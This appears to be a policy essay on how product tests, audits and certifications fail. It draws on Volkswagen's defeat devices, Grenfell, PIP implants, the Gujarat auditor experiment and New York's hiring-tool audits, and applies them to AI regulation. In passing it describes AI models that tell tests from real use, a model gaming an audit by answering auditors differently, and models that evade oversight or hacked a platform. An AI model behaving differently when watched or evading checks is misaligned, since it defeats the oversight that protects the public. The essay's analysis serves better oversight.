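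Developers know their models better than regulators do, which is a good reason to let them propose tests and safeguards but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk the public should bear. German banks also knew their borrowers better than the supervisor did, and they used that knowledge to set interest rates while reporting something else to it.

Catching an AI developer understating its risk would be much harder than catching a bank. If a bank reports a default probability of 1% on 10,000 loans and the true figure is 1.5%, about 150 borrowers default in a year instead of 100. Chance alone would usually change the number of defaults by only about ten, or more in a recession. If five AI developers each estimate their yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1% and the true figure is 1%, there is still a 0.99^15 = 86% chance that no catastrophe happens in three years, in which case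 their estimates would look fine.

For this reason, AI regulators cannot wait for outcomes to expose a bad estimate, so they need to see the evidence behind each estimate. Brinsa's comparison of the two versions of Anthropic's report shows how much a reader can miss without that evidence. Outside auditors could help if they had the right to see everything.

A floor is harder to copy because AI has no standard approach to compare plans with. But a law could set a few minimum conditions that apply whatever the plan contains, such as testing whether a model can evade oversight before allowing staff to use it widely. It could also require developers to use the upper end of an uncertain estimate. Under that rule, a range of 1.3 to 3 would have counted as exceeding a threshold of 2.

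Some developers now want stricter rules. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, a month after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). An expert told Fortune that tougher rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Applying the new duties only to developers above the law's $500 million revenue threshold would reduce that risk, but a small company with a dangerous model would still not have to write a plan.

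## Systems that pass the test and fail in use

A minimum condition on an AI model, such as a limit on how often it evades oversight, is only as reliable as the test used to check it. Even an honestly conducted test leaves some doubt, because a rare failure may not occur during it. The doubt is much greater if the model behaves differently in the test than in use.

### What a clean test result proves

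If a system fails in a share p of its uses, the chance that n independent tests resembling real use all miss the failure is (1 − p)^n.

If the emergency-call software puts a person in cardiac arrest at the bottom of the queue in one call in 1,000, a provider that runs 1,000 test calls has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of never seeing this error. With 3,000 test calls, the chance falls to 5%.

The formula also works in reverse. A provider that has seen no failures in n tests may want to know how high p could still be. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the one for which

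(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean test calls, the error rate is probably below one in 1,000. In a region with 100,000 calls a year, that still allows up to 100 errors a year. To lower that limit to one a year, the provider would need 300,000 clean tests.

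The rule breaks down if the tests leave out part of real use. If the missing conditions make up a share w of use, the system could fail every time they occur, and the limit on the overall failure rate becomes

w + (1 − w) × 3/n.

If one caller in ten has a strong accent and the test calls include none of these callers, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10.1% after 3,000 test calls without a failure, and still about 10% after three million.

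A passing result is also unreliable if the provider tests many versions and reports only the best. If a dangerous version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a provider that tries 27 such versions has a 1 − 0.95^27 = 75% chance that at least one passes. The AI Act requires a provider to keep "all test reports", which should include the failures, but under internal control no outsider would notice a missing report before sale.

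If the system can tell a test from real use, it has two failure rates, one for each. Clean tests limit only the first.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In an official test, the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. When these matched the test, the car ran its emission controls in full. On the road, it turned them down and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs.

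These cars passed official tests from the 2009 model year onwards. The problem came to light through a small project in which the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on the road. The university team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

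For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable analysers to three cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and up a mountain road in California. California's regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The report does not name the models, but journalists later identified them.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
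| --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not part of the laboratory tests | Within the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route |

The team found no fault codes in any of the cars. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the limit, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches of motorway with cruise control on. Its hardware could therefore meet the limit outside the laboratory, at least some of the time. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars.

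Volkswagen at first blamed the high emissions on technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. Regulators tested the repaired cars, found that emissions were still too high and refused to approve the 2016 models. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed defeat devices, the EPA's term for equipment that switches off or weakens emission controls. It later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The EPA added screening for defeat devices to its routine checks.

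US law already banned defeat devices, so the cars never complied. The rule was adequate, but regulators used a published test that the cars' software could detect.

### When the limit applies only in the test

European courts have had to decide harder cases. Many European diesels reduced their emission controls when the air was cold or hot, and their makers said this protected the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against this practice. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court took "normal use" to mean real driving conditions, not approval-test conditions. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the court considered temperatures below 15°C normal in the EU and held that even a device that prevents serious engine damage is illegal if it operates for most of the year. Volkswagen replied that its cars kept their exhaust controls fully active down to 10°C and below, and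 that the ruling confirmed its position.

Britain's High Court has since read the rule much more narrowly. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that about 1.6 million people had sued carmakers over diesel emissions, and that the first trial examined 20 sample cars. The summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) records that both sides agreed the cars did not have to meet the test's emission limits outside the test. The judge held that a defeat device must sense something about the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. It was not enough to show that the controls worked less well on the road.

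Most of the allegations failed on that definition, though the judge found one defeat device in some Mercedes cars and one in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. Most would still have failed on a broader definition, but she would have found defeat devices in cars from every lead manufacturer. The claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), object that she declined to follow several EU rulings, and they intend to seek permission to appeal. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes argued at a later hearing that drivers suffered no loss.

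The same car may therefore be legal in Britain and illegal in France. In Britain it could be a compliant-but-unsafe system in the strict sense, because the limit on harmful emissions applies only while the car is being tested on rollers. The AI Act is better drafted on this point, since Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. But an authority would still have to prove that the system performs worse in use, and the High Court found no entirely satisfactory method of isolating the effect of a single software setting on a car's emissions. Isolating the cause of worse performance may be no easier in a model with billions of parameters.

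### Fuel figures and on-road tests

Carmakers can also get a misleading result without any illegal software. In the EU, a car's official carbon dioxide emissions are measured in a laboratory. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that cars that entered service in 2001 emitted 4% more on the road than in the laboratory, and that by 2016 the gap had reached 37%.

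The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2015) attributed more than half of the gap to leeway in the laboratory procedure. A carmaker could, for example, start the test with a fully charged battery. About a tenth came from technologies that did better in the test than in traffic, such as systems that stop the engine when the car is standing still. The car stood still for about a quarter of the old test.

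The EU replaced this test from 2017 with a longer and faster one, and the gap shrank. Drivers' fuel records, the source of the 37% figure, show a gap of 11% to 12% for cars from 2021 to 2023. On-board fuel meters, which the EU has required since 2021, show a gap of 18% to 19%. Both sources show the gap slowly growing again.

The new test works badly for plug-in hybrids because it assumes that people drive them mostly on electricity. In a simplified example, a car that emits 160 grams per kilometre on petrol gets an official figure of 24 if the test assumes 85% electric driving, but it emits 144 if its owner drives only 10% on electricity. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports similar averages for 2024, with 24 grams officially and 145 on the road. T&E campaigns for cleaner transport, but its figures come from the EU's environment agency. The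 EU plans to lower the assumed electric share in 2027, and carmakers are lobbying against the change.

The effect on policy is large. Official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. When zero-emission cars are excluded, the official fall was 16% and the estimated real fall was 1%.

For NOx, the EU moved part of the test onto the road. New models approved since September 2017 have had to pass a 90 to 120 minute drive through towns, countryside and motorways while portable equipment measures their emissions. The EU had been working on stricter tests since 2007, and the Joint Research Centre had been finding excess diesel emissions since 2012, so the scandal probably sped up a change already under way.

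In the summer of 2018, roadside sensors in Paris measured more than 180,000 vehicles. TRUE's *On-road motor vehicle emissions in Paris* (2019) reports that diesels built to the newest standard, Euro 6, emitted six times the laboratory limit for NOx. Nearly all of them would have been approved before road tests began. In later roadside measurements in Edinburgh and Glasgow, diesels approved with a road test emitted about 60% less NOx on average than earlier ones. Most still exceeded the laboratory limit, but the first road tests allowed 2.1 times that limit. From measurements across Europe between 2013 and 2023, TU Dresden (2025) concluded that road tests had finally brought diesel cars into line with requirements.

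None of these studies was an experiment, and emission controls also improved over the period. But earlier standards had repeatedly tightened the laboratory limit without reducing emissions on the road much, so the new test is the most likely cause. It worked better than the new fuel test, which is still a fixed laboratory procedure that carmakers can design for.

### The fire tests behind Grenfell Tower

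A manufacturer can also test a different product from the one it sells. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation.

Celotex made most of the insulation on the tower. To sell it for tall buildings, the company needed a complete wall containing it to pass a large-scale fire test. The first wall failed. For the second, in May 2014, Celotex added fire-resistant boards at points critical to the result, and the wall passed. The test report did not mention the boards, and the company used the report to market the insulation.

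Kingspan's insulation passed a similar test in 2005. The next year the company changed the foam's composition, and walls with the new version did disastrously in later tests. Kingspan kept using the 2005 result for years.

Arconic made the cladding panels on Grenfell Tower. Builders could rivet the panels flat to a wall or fold them into a box shape called a cassette, and they used cassettes on the tower. The cassettes performed far worse than the riveted panels in fire tests, and Arconic concealed this from the body that certified its product.

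In late 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new residential buildings in England taller than 18 metres, rather than relying on better tests alone. The ban is a design rule, so it is rigid, but a manufacturer cannot get around it with a favourable test result.

### Choosing a flattering fairness measure

AI providers have a further option, because the same results can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. Say a company's CV-sorting tool reads foreign CVs less well than domestic ones:

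| | Domestic CVs | Foreign CVs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Shortlisted | 300 | 300 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 280 | 160 |

The tool shortlists 30% of applicants with domestic CVs and 30% of those with foreign CVs, so a provider that compares shortlisting rates finds no difference. But a qualified applicant has a 70% chance of being shortlisted with a domestic CV and a 40% chance with a foreign one.

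COMPAS is a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of the white ones. The tool's maker replied that among defendants with a high-risk rating, about the same share of each group did reoffend. Both claims were correct, and researchers then proved that no imperfect tool can satisfy both measures if two groups reoffend at different rates. A provider therefore has to choose between the measures, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it chose on principle or for convenience. A regulator can avoid this problem by naming the measure in advance.

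Companies can select explanations in the same way. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that has to explain an opaque model with a set of simple rules. Many such sets agree with the model on most decisions. Using data on income and reoffending, the paper shows that the company can search these sets for one that looks considerably fairer than the model. The chosen rules describe the model's decisions correctly for most people, but incorrectly for some of those it discriminates against.

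More recently, researchers have studied whether an auditor can prevent manipulation. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Tredan and colleagues (2024) studied auditors who can only send queries to a model. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing queries beats picking them at random. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) considered the case of a company that gives the auditor different answers from those it gives its users. An auditor who already knows many of the correct answers can limit how much unfairness the company hides, because altered answers will often be wrong. This fails if the auditor's data set is public, since the company can then prepare for it. An authority that wants to test CV-sorting tools should therefore collect its own CVs and keep them secret.

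Even an honest and well-chosen measure can miss the harm if it is applied at the wrong stage. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, simulated a company that uses a language model to summarise CVs for its recruiters. A natural fairness test checks whether the summaries are equally good for applicants of different races. A model that did well on this test could still lead to more unequal interview decisions than its rivals. They also found that a model's apparent bias changed with the attack testers used, the length of the conversation and the settings that a customer can adjust after purchase. Because the hiring decisions were simulated, the results show that such tests can mislead, but not how often they do. A rule could require interview decisions to be compared as well as summaries, although the provider would then need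 data that only its customers have.

### A special version on a leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released a language model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the version that the public could download, it ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena changed its own policies in response.

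Meta had also tested 27 versions in private before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, 2025). Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 versions raises the score even if they are all equally good. If chance variation in each score has a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average.

Meta's chatbot popularity score put nobody at risk, and no law required Meta to enter the version it released. But Celotex's fire test shows how dangerous it can be to test one version and supply another when safety depends on the result. An assessor can prevent this fairly cheaply by testing the model through an ordinary customer account and repeating the test after major updates.

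### One robustness claim under several tests

An honest provider can still report a number that depends on its choice of test. Researchers measure an image classifier's robustness as the share of images it still classifies correctly after an attacker slightly alters them. The usual test lets the attacker change every pixel by a small amount. Other tests limit the total change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot.

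In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested ten models from a public leaderboard, which had scored between 43% and 71% on the usual test, against several types of attack. Their scores were 12.3 percentage points lower than on the usual test when averaged over the attack types, and 23.5 points lower under the type that was worst for each model. The exact drop depends on how strong an attack of each type the tester allows, and the study is by a single independent researcher. But the direction agrees with older evidence that Talluri cites. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks, and all but one were less robust than their developers had reported, often by more than 10 points.

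A provider could state the higher figure in its instructions, describe the test accurately and argue that the attacks it chose were "appropriate" under Article 15. A standard that required providers to state the worst result across a fixed list of attacks would remove that choice, although attackers would not keep to the list.

### Sampling from real use

Some AI models can now distinguish tests from real use, as Volkswagen's software did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, found that this has become more common, which means dangerous capabilities may go undetected before release.

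The closest equivalent of a road test is to draw the sample from real use. An ambulance service could pick 3,000 calls a year at random from its live system and have senior dispatchers rank them without seeing the software's answers. The software cannot treat these calls differently, because the service chooses them only afterwards. About 300 would come from callers with strong accents. At the software's 18% error rate for these callers, the dispatchers should find about 54 errors, compared with nine at the 3% rate for everyone else. That gap would be obvious in the first year.

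By then, though, the software would have delayed some ambulances. The service could avoid this by first running the software alongside its dispatchers for a few months, recording its rankings without using them. That works for a system with one job and a steady supply of real cases. The developer of a general-purpose model has no real cases of uses that its customers have not yet invented, so part of the sampling has to wait until the model is on the market.

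## Auditors and certifiers who miss or overlook hazards

An ambulance service that samples its own calls wants to find the software's mistakes, but an assessor whom the software company chose and pays has less reason to look for them. If the assessor reports a serious hazard, the company may lose sales and hire a different assessor next time.

Some assessors pass a hazardous product because they lack the skill to recognise the hazard in the evidence they see. Training or specialist staff can fix that. Others lack access to the test data, the model or the factory floor, and they need a legal right to see it. An assessor may also lack independence. It could find and report the hazard, but doing so would cost it money, and more training or access won't change that.

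All of these failures produce the same clean report, so an outsider can't easily tell them apart. One way to distinguish them is to compare assessors who look at the same thing but answer to different people. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

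### PIP breast implants

About 300,000 women worldwide received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality management system since 1997. The approved design used a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. A British government review later found that PIP implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands.

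EU law at the time required TÜV to audit PIP's quality management system, review the design file for its implants and inspect the company periodically. It allowed unannounced visits and product tests but required neither. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined its business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had staff hide the unapproved silicone before the visits. French regulators discovered the silicone in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

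In 2013, a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud. Courts found it harder to decide what TÜV owed the patients. One German patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that PIP was not using the approved gel. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim. In another case in 2020, however, it held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021. TÜV has maintained that it did its job properly and that PIP deceived it.

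TÜV could have visited PIP unannounced and asked for its invoices, so its lack of access was partly its own choice. No court found that TÜV knew of the fraud or was lenient to keep PIP as a client. But when thorough checks are optional, a notified body that insists on them is slower and more expensive than its competitors, and manufacturers can choose one of those instead. If the law requires every notified body to do the same checks, none loses business by doing them.

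### The medical device reform and its costs

Concern about notified bodies extended beyond PIP. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) described several years of growing worry about how Europe approved high-risk devices such as hip replacements and pacemakers. In the United States, a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration, decides whether to approve such devices.

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years and check whether the amount of approved raw material it had bought matched the number of products it had made. The raw material check could have exposed PIP. Under a regulation from the same year, experts from the Commission and other member states began helping to assess notified bodies, a task previously left to each member state. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies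 to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, but they must tell it if another one has refused them.

The reform made assessors scarce. There were about 80 notified bodies for medical devices when the scandal broke, but only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates. Doctors warned that some specialised devices, including ones for children with heart defects, were disappearing from the market. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, so patients had to rely for longer on certificates issued under the old rules.

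### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The AI Act could run into the same shortage. Member states' slow designation of notified bodies has already helped to delay the high-risk duties. The Medical Device Regulation had about 20 notified bodies four years after it entered into force. At that pace, the AI Act would have 20 in August 2028, eight months after the duties for Annex III uses begin. It needs fewer at first because providers assess most of those uses themselves, but demand could rise quickly if the Commission required outside assessment for emergency-call software or CV sorting. The Commission's public NANDO database lists the bodies that have been designated.

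The AI Act's inspection rules are closer to the old medical device rules than to the reformed ones. Annex VII requires a notified body to audit the provider's quality management system periodically and allows extra tests of the AI system during these audits, but it does not require surprise visits. With notice of a visit, an AI provider could remove awkward test results from a shared folder, much as a device maker could hide drums of silicone.

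The Act bars notified bodies from helping to design the systems they assess, but it lets providers choose and pay the body that assesses them. The best experiment on auditors tested changing who chooses and pays them.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new licence every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

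Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to the reform and left the rest under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

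- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a few weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

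Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-check factories under the old system without warning the auditors. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking too good.

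The table combines all the pollutants and follows from the study's estimates.

| | Re-checks within the limit | Auditors' readings within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | 56% | 85% |
| Reform | 62% | 67% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to 5. It did not require better auditors. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the reform. These auditors knew how to measure pollution and had access to the chimneys, but under the old system they had no reason to report what they found.

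Re-checking one reading in five is enough to deter an auditor who lies often. If an auditor falsifies ten readings, the chance that the re-checks miss all of them is 0.8^10, or 11%.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories under the reform was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so that those just over it had little to fear from an honest report.

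The study cannot separate the effects of the four parts, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also doubt that some parts would work alone. For example, a lenient auditor would still attract clients if auditors were not randomly assigned. The study convinced Gujarat's regulator to adopt random assignment of auditors for its own audit system in 2015.

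### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has had the closest AI equivalent since July 2023. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year, and to publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

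For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 for the audit reports and applicant notices required by New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Most of the others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or count for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

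The published audits look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, while auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer's lawyers might well recommend withholding an audit, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day and a bad ratio could be evidence in a much larger discrimination suit.

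That companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and found problems with skill, access and independence:

- **Skill:** Auditors had no agreed standards or qualifications. One described a client who had no data on applicants' gender and simply assumed that half were women.
- **Access:** Employers usually rent their tools, and the law places no duties on the vendors. Some vendors refused to share data, and confidentiality agreements blocked other requests.
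- **Independence:** Many auditors worked for companies they already knew, and some also sold them advice. A few employers had another department of their own company do the audit.

One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that would give "stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

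The city could have caught bad audits by re-checking them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. Staff of the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. If all 17 were real, the department caught at most 6% of the breaches. The department takes no fees from employers, so a conflict of interest is an unlikely explanation. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

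The department also waited for complaints, but few complaints could reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% were misrouted. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including more thorough reviews of bias audits, but declined to search for violations proactively or to investigate all 17 possible breaches. Its enforcement may be getting stricter under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decision-making one of its priorities.

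### The accusations against Delve

New York's auditors had to produce numbers, but security certification depends more on documents, which are easier to copy. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, an American start-up, of faking audits. The author's employer was a Delve client. Delve sells software that helps companies get a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on their security controls, or a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

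deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms signed nearly identical reports for different clients. The author also alleges that the software offered clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and published a web page listing their security measures before they had done any work. The article relies on the author's own experience, conversations with other clients and a set of leaked reports.

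Delve denied the accusations when clients asked about the leak and, according to the author, blamed jealous competitors. The accusations remain allegations. Similar wording in many reports proves little by itself, because honest auditors also use templates. The audit firms' working papers would be better evidence, because they should show who tested what and when.

Even if the accusations are wrong, the author's account of the purchase shows how a cheap audit can suit both buyer and seller. Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a security test. The author's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. In Gujarat, too, audits priced below the cost of the work required suited both sides. The customers who later rely on the certificate lose out, and they have no part in choosing the auditor. Companies also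 pay for their own ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

### Independent audits of frontier developers

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants outside auditors to examine the companies that build the most capable models. In January 2026 he launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to promote the idea (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Fortune, 2026).

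*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper led by AVERI, defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, along with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would get secure access to non-public information. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit can prove. The lowest level covers a system over a limited period, while the highest involves continuous verification that is meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss such deception as the "Volkswagen problem" and argue for auditing whole organisations instead of single models.

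The levels deal well with access, which was a serious problem in New York and in the outside reviews of Anthropic's risk report. They also let a buyer distinguish a two-week check from a year of monitoring. But the Gujarat auditors already had access, and their reports improved when the factories stopped choosing and paying them. The assurance levels do not settle who chooses and pays the auditors of AI developers. The Decoder reports that, without a legal mandate, AVERI hopes business customers and insurers will demand audits. That could get audits started quickly, but a developer that needs an audit to win customers will prefer an auditor who is likely to approve its work. It would be better for the insurer to choose the auditor, because insurers pay if something goes wrong and so have a stronger interest in the truth.

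A law could copy Gujarat more closely. Developers would pay into a fund, a regulator would assign auditors from an approved list, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. Three differences would make this harder than auditing factories:

- Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms to choose from. Few organisations can test a frontier model, and many of their staff have worked for the developers or may want to. Random assignment does little if there are only two or three candidates.
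- The engineering colleges could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. A second AI team can rerun a test on a saved copy of the model, but it cannot re-measure a judgment that the safeguards are adequate.
- A factory audit has many readings, while one result may decide whether a model is safe to release. An auditor who hides a single bad result has an 80% chance of escaping a random 20% re-check. The second team should therefore always repeat the tests on which the release depends, and choose only the others at random.

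Honest audit reports also have little effect unless regulators can act on them. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, while a New York employer with a terrible impact ratio only has to publish it. An accurate audit of a frontier developer would also do little under SB 53, because the law gives nobody the power to reject a poor safety plan.

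### Evaluators inside the companies

Another option is to place government evaluators inside AI companies permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. It chooses and pays the inspectors, limits how long they stay at one plant, and recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry. Much as in Gujarat, the plants pay for the inspections but cannot replace an inspector they dislike. The inspectors can also walk around the plant every day. PIP hid silicone before each visit, which would have been much harder with inspectors permanently on site.

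Inspectors can miss a hazard even when they see signs of it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining about a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water. The US Government Accountability Office later found that the resident inspectors had known of signs of the leak but had not recognised how serious they were. The inspectors had independence and access, but they did not know enough about this type of corrosion.

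A resident evaluator at an AI company would face more unfamiliar warning signs than a reactor inspector does, because AI changes faster than reactors do. A resident who spends years among the same engineers may also start to share their assumptions. Regular visits by outside specialists, who repeat part of the resident's work without seeing the resident's results, would help with both problems. The regulator would also learn how much its own evaluators miss, which New York's department learned only when the Comptroller checked its work.

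## Covert tests of approval systems with fake and dangerous products

The New York Comptroller's staff could only re-check audits employers had already published, and could not be sure that all 17 possible breaches they found were real. A covert tester, who applies under a false identity, knows in advance what is wrong with the product. Government investigators and journalists have used this method to test approvals of energy labels, medical trials, implants and radioactive material. Until providers start taking high-risk systems through the AI Act's approval process, these tests are the closest precedents for submitting a hazardous AI system for approval.

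### Energy Star

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran with the Department of Energy. In 2010, states were about to pay out nearly $300 million in rebates for appliances with the label. In *Energy Star Program* (2010), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes how its investigators applied for the label for products that did not exist.

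The investigators invented four manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the label before any of their products had qualified. The investigators then submitted 20 products with made-up energy data. The early ones resembled real products, and the later ones were absurd.

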